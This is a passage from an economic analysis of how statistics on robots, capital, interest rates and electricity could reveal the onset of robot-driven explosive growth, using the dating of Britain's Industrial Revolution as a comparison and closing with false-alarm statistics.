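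Robot sales to the makers of such machines are also still small. JARA's *マニピュレータ、ロボット統計 受注・生産・出荷（用途別）実績【会員ベース】* (2026) shows that Japanese makers of metalworking machinery received 207 robots from July to September, up from 131 a year earlier. That was about 2% of the robots shipped within Japan.

Order statistics could miss growth as an automated chain became more self-sufficient. A company that made its own machine tools and reducers would not need to order them, so its expansion would not appear in suppliers' order books. Orders at independent suppliers might even fall while the chain grew. To detect this growth, statistical offices would have to ask large manufacturers how many machines they make for their own use, as well as how many they buy.

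## What would national accounts, interest rates and energy use show?

An automated chain that built its own machine tools might not appear in suppliers' order books, but it would still have machinery, produce goods and use electricity. National accountants try to include even the machines that firms make for themselves. But their figures come out later than order data and cover much besides industry, so many other changes can affect them.

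### Nordhaus's model of a singularity

The Yale economist William Nordhaus wrote the best-known attempt to look for runaway growth in economic statistics, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015, revised in 2017 and published in 2021). He defines a singularity as improvements in information technology pushing economic growth higher and higher. For practical purposes, he dates it to when the economy grows by more than 20% a year.

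In his model, the economy produces everything with labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. The capital improves at a constant rate h, and people invest a constant share s of output. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. If it is below 1, capital's share of income shrinks and growth per person fades to zero. If it is above 1, capital's share approaches 100%, and with a fixed number of workers the growth rate approaches

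g = h + s × Y / K

where Y/K is output per unit of capital. Apart from leaving out wear, the second term is the same as in the earlier formula for machines that need no workers. The difference is that Y/K now rises by h every year, so growth accelerates without limit.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. Wages also rose, by 200% a year in year 80, even though workers' share of income shrank toward zero.

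### Six tests

Nordhaus then compared the model's predictions with American data. The table follows the 2017 revision, which has the same six tests as the published paper.

| What to measure | Prediction | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | 1.08 or 0.66 for 1948–2014, depending on whether the estimate allows for a trend in technology | Ambiguous |
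| Productivity growth | Rising | Highest in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital relative to output | Rising faster and faster | Falling slowly | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising slowly | Positive |
| Productivity gains that official figures miss | Faster measured growth in industries that use computers | No general acceleration up to 2014 | Negative |

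The last test is whether measured productivity growth has accelerated outside the computer industry. If statisticians underestimate how much the computers that airlines buy have improved, for example, airlines will seem to produce more from the same inputs, and their measured productivity will rise. Nordhaus looked for such an acceleration and found none.

He extended the two positive trends into the future. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share passes 80%. At the pace since 2000, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to reach the same level. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

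The dates are the weakest part of the paper, because a straight line rules out the acceleration that the model predicts. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* accepted the tests as some evidence against an early singularity but objected that they use a fairly small amount of short-term data. The commenter also doubted that information capital would become so dominant while physical capital kept growing slowly.

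That second doubt matters a great deal for industry. Construction, machinery and metals make up half of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so information capital's share could fall even as the number of robots grew.

Robot-driven growth could also fail Nordhaus's productivity test, which used total factor productivity (TFP). If robots and factories copied themselves by fixed methods, the extra capital would explain all of the extra output, and TFP would not grow. Output per hour of human work would rise sharply, so labour productivity is the better test.

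### The Stanford tracker

In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched the Transformation Tracker, a monthly successor to Nordhaus's tests and the source of the network-adjusted capital shares discussed earlier. It keeps three of his six tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital.

The lab dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain. It also dropped unmeasured productivity because no regular data exist for it, though the lab hopes to add a measure later. It left out the capital-to-output ratio because that ratio could move in either direction. In their place it added output growth, labour productivity, real interest rates, energy use and the network-adjusted shares. All twelve indicators are for the United States.

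The lab grades each indicator in five steps:

1. It arranges the series so that a rise points towards transformation. It converts any share p into ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
2. It fits a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows for the tendency of high values to follow high values.
3. It uses the fitted trend to simulate many artificial histories and fits a new trend to each, because the original trend is itself uncertain.
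4. It simulates the years after 2019 as if the trend had stopped in 2010 and the series had fluctuated around its 2010 level ever since.
5. It compares the actual average over the past year with the simulated averages.

A value at or below the 20th percentile of the simulations counts as contradictory evidence, and one between the 20th and 80th is neutral. Values from the 80th percentile up to the 95th count as mild evidence, and anything higher is strong evidence.

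| Indicator | Reading on 1 July 2026 | Recent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Software and R&D as a share of business capital | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Real interest rates | Mild | Elevated, but not clearly outside the historical range |
| Information processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back at its level of the early 2000s |
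| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Electricity generation growth | Mild | Slightly above average |
| Output growth | Neutral | About average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Primary energy consumption growth | Neutral | About average |

Both network-adjusted shares were also neutral, so the July total was two strong, four mild and six neutral indicators. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". Its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) gives the May count as two strong, three mild and seven neutral, so one indicator had moved up by July.

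By chance alone, about 2.4 of the twelve indicators, or one in five, should be mild or strong at any time. Six is clearly more than that, but several indicators overlap, and old trends can count as new evidence under the fourth step of the method.

For example, a hypothetical share might rise by 0.2 percentage points every year, with random fluctuations of about one point around the trend. By 2026 it is 3.2 points above its 2010 level. The 95th percentile of the simulations would be only about 1.6 points above the 2010 level (ignoring uncertainty about the trend), so the series gets a strong reading even though its trend has not changed. It would have passed that percentile in 2018 or 2019, before the simulated period began.

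The two strong readings may well have arisen this way, since the lab describes both as continuing historical trends. Nordhaus had already found capital's share rising after 2000, long before the present AI boom. The lab chose the 2010 level deliberately, so that persistent trends would count and a series that had been falling would count only after it recovered. That is reasonable for judging whether the economy has moved towards transformation since 2010. To date an onset, it would be better to compare each series with its own extended trend and count only departures from it.

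### Growth of the capital stock

None of the twelve indicators measures the growth rate of the physical capital stock, although machines that make more machines should affect that rate more directly than they affect almost anything else in the national accounts.

Statisticians do not count the machines and buildings in use. They add up past investment and subtract an estimate of wear and ageing:

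K(t) = (1 − d) × K(t−1) + I(t)

Here K is the stock at constant prices, I is the year's investment, and d is the share of the stock that wears out. The approach resembles the IFR's estimate of robots in use, except that a machine's value declines gradually instead of disappearing after 12 years.

The assumptions behind the estimate come from ordinary industry. Machines that ran day and night would probably wear out faster than statisticians assumed. Accountants usually value machines that a firm makes for itself at their production cost, which could fall sharply in an automated chain. The price index would have to separate this fall in cost from a fall in the amount of machinery.

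The factory in the earlier example had to order machines equal to 40% of its stock to grow by 30% in a year. If American manufacturers invested at that rate, they would spend about $2.2 trillion a year, or 83% of the value they add. A small automated chain could reinvest that share of its output long before manufacturing as a whole did, so capital figures for individual industries would be much more useful than the total.

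Capital relative to output is harder to interpret. In Nordhaus's model with a fixed workforce, output grows at α × (k + h), where α is capital's share of income, k is the growth in the amount of capital, and h is the yearly improvement in its quality. The ratio of capital to output therefore grows at

(1 − α) × k − α × h

With a capital share of 40% and machines that improve by 10% a year, the ratio falls unless capital grows by more than 6.7% a year. Once capital's share nears 100%, the ratio falls by 10% a year however fast capital grows. Nordhaus nevertheless predicts a rise, because he counts better machines as more capital. His version of the ratio grows at (1 − α) × (k + h), where α is capital's share, k is capital's growth rate and h is the rate at which machines improve. This is positive until capital's share reaches 100%. The test's result therefore depends on how well statisticians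 adjust for quality.

The ratio of capital to output could also rise first and fall later. During a building boom, half-finished factories add to capital but produce nothing. Once the factories opened and ran around the clock, each dollar of capital would produce more than it does today.

Recent American figures show no surge in factory capital. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) divides economic growth into the contributions of capital, labour and TFP in each industry. The next table gives manufacturing's contributions to growth in the whole economy, in percentage points a year.

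| | 1997–2021 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing capital | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Manufacturing labour | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| Manufacturing TFP | 0.25 | −0.05 |

If manufacturing is about a tenth of the economy and half of its income goes to capital, a contribution of 0.09 points means its capital grew roughly 1.8% a year. Capital growth of 30% a year would have contributed about 1.5 points. The labour figures are even stronger evidence, because American factories expanded after 2021 partly by using more human labour, whereas in the earlier period they had used less and less of it.

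The industries that would have to expand most in Binder's economy have added very little capital. According to BEA, construction, machinery and the two metals industries supplied 0.03 of the 1.10 percentage points that capital added to yearly growth from 1997 to 2024, compared with 0.19 from real estate alone.

China does not regularly publish a comparable official estimate of its manufacturing capital, so economists construct their own from investment data. Official figures show manufacturing investment growing by about 9% in 2024 and by less than 1% in 2025. Capital cannot keep growing much faster than investment for long, so these figures also rule out a lasting surge in manufacturing capital. They would not rule out a small automated chain within such a large sector.

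New kinds of capital can take a long time to appear in the accounts. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) recall that the economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that computers were missing from the productivity statistics. Economists took about 13 years to agree on how much information technology contributed to growth, partly because BEA did not treat software as investment until 1999. BEA's accounts still have no separate line for AI.

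### Interest rates as a forecast

Real interest rates (rates after inflation) could rise years before anything changed in factories, because they depend partly on what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer more interest. The Stanford lab cites a formal version of this argument by Chow and colleagues (2025) and adds that rates should also rise once capital becomes more productive. It measures real rates by the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds.

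A rough calculation shows how large the signal in interest rates might be. Suppose the real rate is 2% and would jump to 30% if explosive growth began, and investors see a 10% chance that it will begin in five years. A bond that pays $100 in ten years is worth about $82 today if explosive growth doesn't begin and $24 if it does. Weighting these values by their probabilities gives a price of about $76 and a yield of 2.7% instead of 2%. If investors thought the chance was 20%, the yield would be 3.6%.

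Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can easily move yields by that much. In early 2000, bonds of this kind yielded more than 4%, and explosive growth did not follow. A moderately high rate is therefore weak evidence. A low rate is more informative because it suggests that few investors expect explosive growth within ten years, although they may be wrong.

Even if investors expected the growth, rates might not rise as far as the example implies. If the owners of automated factories reinvested nearly everything, consumption would grow slowly at first, and people would have less reason to stop saving. A small chain could also pay for its own expansion without borrowing. But fear of a catastrophe could raise rates without any growth, because people save less if they doubt they will live to spend the money.

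Nordhaus, by contrast, wrote in the 2017 revision that real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. This is hard to reconcile with his equations, in which each unit of capital produces more every year, so its owner could afford to pay a higher rate.

### Electricity and data centres

Electricity use is a good check on monetary figures because measuring it doesn't require a price index. An industrial system cannot keep doubling its output of steel and machinery without using a lot more power. But utilities are the slowest sector in Binder's model, so several years of ordinary growth in electricity use would not rule out an onset.

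Data centres can easily be mistaken for robot-driven growth in electricity statistics. One that draws a gigawatt all year uses 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, about 0.2% of the roughly 4,400 billion that American power stations generate. Ten new ones a year would add about two percentage points to annual growth in electricity generation. A million robots averaging 500 watts each would use only half as much electricity as one such data centre. Yet if each did the work of four employees, as Binder assumes, they could replace almost a third of American factory workers. The robots themselves would barely show up in electricity statistics, so any visible increase from robot-driven growth would have to come from the mines, smelters and factories around them.

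The same construction can push up interest rates, because companies that borrow to build data centres compete with other borrowers for savings. The servers count as information processing equipment, and many of the programs that run on them count as software. Spending on data centres could therefore account for all four of the tracker's mild readings, even if robots contributed nothing.

Electricity sales to industrial customers would be a better series to follow than total generation, because American statistics count most data centres as commercial customers. Industrial sales have stayed near 1,000 billion kilowatt-hours a year since the 1990s. A lasting rise, together with faster growth of capital in machinery and metals, would be hard to attribute to data centres. Sales figures would exclude electricity that factories generated for themselves, as an automated chain with its own solar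 panels might.

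## What does dating the Industrial Revolution teach about recognizing a new growth regime?

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the best-documented change from slow to fast economic growth, yet after generations of collecting records, economic historians still disagree about when it began. Some see slow but steady growth from the thirteenth century onwards. Others put the start around 1600, in the 1780s, or with the railways after 1830. Robot-driven industrial growth may therefore not have an obvious starting date, even in hindsight.

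### Three sets of growth figures

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the founding estimates of long-run British growth in 1962. Earlier accounts had often dated the start of the Industrial Revolution to the 1760s and 1770s. According to Knick Harley, in *Foundations of British Quantitative Economic History*, Deane and Cole found no break in those decades, but saw growth accelerate in the 1740s and again in the 1780s and 1790s. Harley and Nicholas Crafts later lowered the estimated growth rates, and Stephen Broadberry and several co-authors rebuilt the series from yearly records of output.

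The table shows annual GDP growth. The first row comes from Crafts (2019), *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, and the other two from Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010), *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*.

| | About 1760–1800 | 1801–1830 |
|---|---|---|
| Based on Deane and Cole | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Crafts and Harley | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Broadberry and van Leeuwen | 1.2% | 1.7% |

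The growth estimates are similar for the late eighteenth century but differ for the early nineteenth. At the older estimate of 2.7% a year, Britain's economy would have more than doubled between 1801 and 1830, while at the newer estimate of 1.7% it would have grown by 63%. Historians broadly agree on the economy's size around 1840, so the slower rate means that it was already about a third larger in 1801 than the old figures implied, and that more of its growth must have happened before then.

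If a new regime begins with the first period in which GDP grows by more than 2% a year, it began in 1801 according to the oldest figures and in 1830 according to Broadberry and van Leeuwen's.

Crafts explains that Deane and Cole overestimated growth after 1801 because they used an unsuitable price index. For the eighteenth century, they used population estimates to set the trend for farming and services, which made up nearly three-quarters of their output index in 1700, and foreign trade for much of the rest. The index therefore accelerates with population in the 1740s and with trade in the 1780s. Harley warns that Deane and Cole came close to circular reasoning when they used population and trade to explain the growth. Their manufacturing index also more than doubled between 1770 and 1800, although their detailed industry figures show textile output rising by only a third.

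### How one fast industry changes the date

The German economist Walther Hoffmann compiled an index of British industrial output that made growth look much faster than it was. He had records for industries that made up only 56% of the total, and he scaled up their weights to cover the rest. This nearly doubled the weights of cotton and iron, which grew far faster than other industries. Harley and Crafts scaled up only the other recorded industries, which assumes that the unrecorded ones grew at a similar pace to those.

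Suppose, as an invented example, cotton output grows by 7% a year and all other industrial output by 1%. If cotton starts at 6% of industry, total growth passes 2% a year after about 20 years. If it starts at 12%, total growth passes 2% after about 7 years. Doubling cotton's initial weight makes the date about 13 years earlier, even though each industry's growth rate is unchanged.

The date also depends on whether one looks at industry or the whole economy. These are Broadberry and van Leeuwen's growth rates per year.

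| | 1700–1760 | 1760–1780 | 1780–1801 | 1801–1830 | 1830–1870 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| GDP per person | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Industrial growth passed 2% a year about fifty years before GDP growth did. Growth per person shows almost no lasting change until after 1830, partly because population was growing quickly too. The figure for 1801–1830 also depends on the method used. It is 0.25% when comparing the two end years and 0.42% when comparing ten-year averages around them.

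None of these series has a sudden jump. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, concludes from recent research that growth accelerated gradually. This contradicts the economist Walt Rostow's account of a "take-off" in the late eighteenth century, with a rapid rise in investment. Crafts also reports, in *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, that Britain was more industrialized by the mid-eighteenth century than scholars had assumed. Output per industrial worker must therefore have grown faster than the revisionists of the 1980s believed, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed.

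### Searching for a break in the trend

Economists can also date the start of growth with a statistical test. They let the average growth rate change at an unknown date, compare how well each possible date fits the data, and calculate the probability that the change occurred then.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, apply this method to English productivity from 1250 onwards. They infer productivity from wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for so long a period. The amount of land is fixed, so when the population grows, each worker has less land to work with and wages fall unless productivity rises. In their simplest model,

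w = φ + a − α × l

where w, a and l are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and the number of workers, φ is a constant, and α measures how strongly extra workers push down wages.

The Black Death, which reached England in 1348, makes it possible to estimate α because it cut the population for reasons unrelated to the economy. Bouscasse and colleagues compare the 1340s with the 1360s. They skip the 1350s because a 1351 law capped wages at their pre-plague level and may have held them down for some years. They estimate α at 0.70. At that value, doubling the population cuts wages by 38% if productivity doesn't change. If the population doubles and wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by 62%.

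By 1630, England had returned to almost exactly the population and wages it had in 1300, which suggests that productivity had hardly changed in more than three centuries. After that, wages were higher than the old relationship between population and wages would predict.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the break most likely came in 1600, with a 60% probability that it came before 1640 and a 73% probability that it came before 1680. They also include a second break in 1810 for the Industrial Revolution, but they chose that date rather than estimating it.

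The size of the later acceleration depends heavily on the model. The table shows productivity growth per decade.

| Included in the model | Before 1600 | From 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Also capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Also a falling need for land | 0% | 2% | 5% |

The estimates also changed between drafts. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) gives growth of 4% a decade up to 1810. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) give 3% up to 1760 and 6% from 1770, and the published article, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), gives 2% for the early period. The revisions changed the date and size of the second acceleration but kept the break in 1600.

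Other historians get quite different results from other data. Broadberry's group finds that GDP per person grew slowly from 1270 onwards. Gregory Clark's productivity series is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues found that a calculation error in Clark's 2010 version, which he corrected in 2016, had created a false drop of about 22% between 1540 and 1550.

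### How production became less dependent on land

Before coal was widely used, most energy came from the land, which grew food for workers and horses and wood for fuel. Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce the historian E. A. Wrigley's figures for energy use in England and Wales, from which one can calculate each source's share.

| | 1560 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy (petajoules) | 65 | 169 | 231 | 517 | 1,835 |
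| From animals, people and firewood | 88% | 49% | 37% | 18% | 7% |
| From coal | 11% | 50% | 61% | 79% | 92% |

In the full model, 1% more land raised output by 0.54% before 1760 but by only 0.29% in 1860. Doubling both the workforce and the capital on the same land would therefore have raised output by 38% before 1760 and by 64% in 1860.

The main evidence for this change is the price of land. England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and capital grew even faster. If land had remained as important as before, rents would have soared, but they rose only modestly. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that much of the Industrial Revolution's rapid growth came from substitution, as production moved to methods that needed less land.

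Imports could also have held rents down. Britain's cotton mills used fibre grown on American land, which reduced demand for English land independently of coal. The model also assumes that land's importance stayed constant until the 1760s, partly because the capital data begin then. But coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, so land's importance may have begun to change much earlier.

Steam engines cannot explain the early acceleration. Crafts estimates that they added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830, and *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2004) also finds that their effect was small and came late. In the early decades, coal probably mattered more for heat than for mechanical power.

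Growth by substitution is also hard to see in total factor productivity (TFP). Crafts estimates that TFP grew 0.2% a year in 1800–1830, compared with 1.3% in older estimates. TFP growth passed 1% only after 1856. An observer who relied on TFP, as one of Nordhaus's tests does, would not have recognized the new regime until almost a century after its traditional starting date.

### Labour in the place of land

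Labour may now be in the position land was in before coal. The number of workers grows slowly and limits output, and machines might replace workers much as coal replaced firewood. The modern equivalent of modest land rents would be a total wage bill that grew far more slowly than output.

The parallel is weak. Coal reduced the need for land mainly as a source of energy, but machines would have to replace workers in hundreds of different tasks. The Industrial Revolution is also a poor example of an economy ending its dependence on workers. Crafts's *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* finds that labour's share of national income changed little. In the model of Bouscasse and colleagues, labour became more important as land became less so, and the extra output from 1% more labour rose from 0.23% to 0.36%.

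The Industrial Revolution does not show how fast robot-driven growth could be. After land lost its importance, the number of workers still limited growth, which settled at two to three percent a year. If machines could replace workers, the remaining limits would be raw materials, energy and the time needed to build things.

Wages could mislead an observer of either the Industrial Revolution or a robot boom. Real wages in England fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, although productivity rose. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the fall to rapid population growth, whereas Friedrich Engels blamed capitalists for taking the gains. If wages stagnated during a robot boom, economists would have to work out whether machines were replacing workers or more people were looking for work.

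### What contemporaries noticed

The leading economists of the time did not expect lasting growth. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, in the decades when later accounts place the start of the Industrial Revolution. He thought a country would eventually acquire all the wealth that its soil, climate and location allowed, and then stop growing. He also reported the common belief that Britain's population would take at least five hundred years to double. By Broadberry and van Leeuwen's figures, the population was already growing fast enough to double in 112 years, and after 1801 it grew fast enough to double in 49.

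People at the time disputed basic facts. The philosopher Richard Price argued in 1780 that England's population had shrunk since 1688, and Britain did not hold a census until 1801.

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would keep pushing wages back towards subsistence. In 1817, David Ricardo expected farmers to move onto poorer land as the population grew. Food would become more expensive, landlords would collect higher rents, and profits would fall until investment stopped. He accepted that better machinery and imported grain could delay this outcome. Both men described the earlier economy reasonably well, but they published just as land was becoming less important.

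People noticed at the time that some industries were changing quickly. In 1814, the magistrate and statistician Patrick Colquhoun marvelled at the progress of British manufacturing over the previous thirty years, pointing to steam engines and textile machinery. Observers could see new mills, but they had no GDP figures to show whether the whole economy was growing faster.

The term "industrial revolution" came later still. The French economist Adolphe Blanqui used it in 1837, and Engels used it in German in 1845. It became common in English after Arnold Toynbee's lectures appeared in 1884, more than 120 years after the start of the period they covered.

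### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson treats the Industrial Revolution as one of several similar changes in the growth rate of world output. He fits a few periods of steady exponential growth to estimates of output over two million years. Output doubled roughly every 230,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and another 60 times faster with industry. If a third change were of similar size, output would double every three weeks to three months.

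Hanson says the data only weakly suggest such a change, and two transitions are very few to extrapolate from. His method also does not determine how many modes there were, because three modes that blend into one another and a sum of four exponentials both fit the data well.

The early data are the biggest weakness. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that estimates of ancient population are too unreliable to show how growth changed. Estimates of early output depend largely on those population figures, so they are at least as unreliable.

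Even in England, one of the best-documented medieval economies, growth at the pace of Hanson's farming mode is indistinguishable from no growth. World population estimates for 1200–1500 imply growth of 0.6% a decade, which doubles the population in about 1,200 years. In the model of Bouscasse and colleagues, this corresponds to productivity growth of 0.4% a decade. They estimate that productivity growth in England before 1600 was zero, but the plausible range runs from −1% to 2% a decade.

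### What carries over to robots

British industry accelerated decades before the whole economy did, which supports watching machinery and metals separately, as Binder's models also suggest. But a surge in some industries need not lead to a new regime. The historian Jack Goldstone uses the term "efflorescences" for long periods of prosperity that eventually faded, such as those in Song China and the Dutch golden age. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that productivity growth of only 3% a decade could eventually double wages in an economy that still depended heavily on land. Someone living through such a period could easily have believed that permanent growth had begun.

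Britain differed from these cases because land became less important while output grew. For robots, the corresponding check is whether human hours per unit of output keep falling throughout the supply chain. Without that evidence, a boom in machinery could be another efflorescence.

Anyone dating the start would still have to state which series, weights and edition of the data they used. But the same mistakes would shift the date less if growth were much faster. In the cotton example, doubling the fast industry's starting weight moved the date by 13 years. If an automated chain doubled every year while the rest of industry grew by 3%, overestimating its starting share twofold would move the date by about one year.

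## How soon after the start could it be recognized?

Historians still disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, but a government that has to plan power stations or enforce a treaty would need to recognize robot-driven growth within a few years. Recognition has to wait until a statistic starts to move, someone publishes it, and observers rule out an ordinary upswing or an error that a later revision will correct, which is often the slowest step.

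### Eight indicators compared

The table uses the same invented chain as before, now set in the United States. The chain starts at 0.1% of the economy's output and doubles every year while everything else grows by 3%. A series "moves" in the first year it grows about five percentage points faster than usual. The waiting times for ruling out an upswing are rough judgements based on how much each series normally varies.

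| Indicator | Series moves | Wait for publication | Wait to rule out an upswing | Recognition after onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year real interest rate | Possibly before onset | None | Rates alone can't rule it out | Never on its own |
| Japanese machine tool orders | Months before the machines arrive | 11 days | 3 years | About 3 years, if the chain buys Japanese tools |
| American robot installations | Year 1 | About 6 months | 1 more year | 2.5 years |
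| World stock of robots | Year 4 | 9 months | 1 more year | 6 years |
| American machinery output | Year 3 | A few weeks | 3 more years | 6 years |
| Total American output | Year 7 | About a month | 1 more year | 8 years |
| Electricity sold to industry | Year 7 or later | About 2 months | 1–2 more years | 8 years or more |
| Human hours per machine, suppliers included | At onset | 6–12 months, if someone ran a yearly survey | 3 years of growth | 4 years |

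Publication waits for American official statistics are approximate, and a government shutdown can lengthen them.

Robot installations do well in this comparison because robots, though only 1.4% of the output of Binder's fastest-growing economy, are an even smaller part of today's. American industries sell roughly $50 trillion of goods and services a year, so a chain with 0.1% of those sales would produce $50 billion of output, including $700 million of robots. American factories installed about $1.2 billion of robots in 2025. If the chain's robots doubled in a year and those other installations grew by 5%, the total would rise by 40%.

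This is the best case, because it assumes that the machines meet the IFR's definition and that their makers report them.

The dates also depend heavily on how fast the chain grows. If it doubled only every two years, total output would not rise noticeably until about year 17.

### How many yearly releases would it take?

The IFR's installation figures show how hard it is to tell a lasting rise from a boom. *Executive Summary World Robotics 2016 Industrial Robots* (IFR, 2016) gives yearly installations from 2003 to 2015, and *World Robotics 2022* (IFR, 2022) continues the series to 2021. With later figures added, installations grew by an average of 12% a year between 2004 and 2025, but the standard deviation of annual growth, a measure of how far individual years typically fall from the average, was 27 percentage points.

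The financial crisis accounts for much of this variation. Installations fell from 113,000 in 2008 to 60,000 in 2009, then recovered to 121,000 in 2010. Without 2009 and 2010, average growth in installations is 11%, with a standard deviation of 14 points. The stock of robots grows much more steadily. From 2018 to 2025 its growth stayed between about 9% and 15%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, compared with 12 points for installations in the same years.

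Suppose an observer wants a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time and detects 90% of real changes. If σ is the standard deviation and Δ is the increase in average growth, the number of yearly figures needed is about

n = (2.93 × σ / Δ)²

The 2.93 comes from the normal distribution and combines the two error rates. With σ at 14 points and normal growth at 11%, the formula gives these results.

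| New lasting growth of installations | Yearly releases needed | Time from the start of faster growth to the last release |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 20 | About 21 years |
| 30% | 5 | 5.75 years |
| 50% | 2 | 2.75 years |
| 100% | 1 | 1.75 years |

An observer could therefore recognize yearly doublings from a single release, but recognizing growth at the 30% threshold could take nearly six years. The formula assumes that each year's growth is independent of the last, which is too optimistic because good years tend to come in runs. From 2013 to 2017, installations grew by an average of 20.5% a year, just under the rate of about 21% that would have set off an alarm in a five-year test.

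At the time, that boom looked likely to last. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019) noted that installations had never grown so strongly and forecast 583,520 for 2022. Installations fell in 2019 and still had not reached the 2022 forecast in 2024. After the next surge, in 2021, the IFR forecast 653,000 installations for 2024, but Müller later reported 542,076.

A simple rule can do better than the formula. Since 2003, installations have grown by more than 30% in four separate years, but the growth in two of those years was partly a recovery from a slump.

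| Year | Growth over the year before | Growth over the highest earlier year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 102% | 1% |
| 2011 | 37% | 37% |
| 2017 | 32% | 32% |
| 2021 | 31% | 22% |

A rule that gives an alarm after any single year of growth above 30% would have given four false alarms. Requiring two such years in a row would have left one, in 2011. Also measuring growth from the highest earlier year would have removed that one, and the rule would still be a year faster than a three-year rule. But a rule is easy to fit to 22 years of known data, so this one would probably do worse in future booms.

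The steadier stock figures don't solve the problem. If installations grew by 30% a year from 2026, stock growth would not pass 15%, the top of its recent range, until the third year. The IFR calculates each stock figure from 12 years of installations, and consecutive figures share 11 of those years, so three high readings in a row are much weaker evidence than three independent ones. JARA's *Operational stock of industrial robots at year-end in selected countries* shows growth in China's stock slowing every year after 2021, from 28% that year to 15.5% in 2024, although an observer who saw the 2021 figure might have expected growth to pass 30% soon.

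Revisions and changes in reporting add further uncertainty. The IFR's *Record 2.7 Million Robots Work In Factories Around The Globe* (2020) put installations in 2019 at 373,000, a fall of 12%. In 2022, the IFR's figure for the same year was 391,000, a fall of only 8%. South Korean installations appeared to jump by 55% in 2015, partly because some companies had just started reporting. The IFR estimated the true increase at 30–35%. Correcting for this would lower that year's worldwide growth from 15% to about 12.5%. An error of that size is too small to hide a doubling, but large enough to matter when growth is near a threshold.

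### More indicators, more false alarms

Watching more series helps an observer catch a real start, but it also creates more chances for error. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows twelve indicators and treats readings at or above the 95th percentile as strong evidence. Suppose that in ordinary times each indicator passes that level 5% of the time and that all twelve are independent. The chance that at least one passes it is

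1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

The indicators are not independent, though. Three measure growth in output or productivity, three measure capital's share of income or prices, three measure information capital, two measure energy and one measures interest rates. If the indicators within each group always moved together, they would amount to only five indicators, and the chance of at least one false alarm would fall to 23%.

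Correlation does, however, raise the chance of several false alarms at once. With twelve independent indicators, the chance that three or more pass the 95th percentile in ordinary times is about 2%. With the five groups it is about 14%, because all three indicators in a group of three give false alarms together. An observer who saw three strong readings and treated them as independent would be far too confident.

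Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. Even with five independent groups, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent yearly checks is 92%. A stricter cut-off would reduce this chance, but the indicators would also miss more real starts or catch them later. With twelve independent indicators and a cut-off at the 99.6th percentile for each, the chance of any false alarm in one check would be about 5%.

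### How much should one alarm change a forecast?

Suppose the chance that robot-driven growth starts in a given year is 2%. A signal catches 90% of real starts and gives a false alarm in 10% of other years. In 1,000 such years, growth would start in 20, and the signal would catch 18 of them. It would also give 98 false alarms in the other 980 years. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore

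18 / (18 + 98) = 16%

Most alarms would be false even though the signal is fairly accurate, simply because real starts are so rare.

Odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, make it easier to add more signals. An alarm from this signal multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and no alarm divides them by 9.

| Evidence | Probability that growth has started |
|---|---|
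| Before any signal | 2% |
| One alarm | 16% |
| Two independent alarms | 62% |
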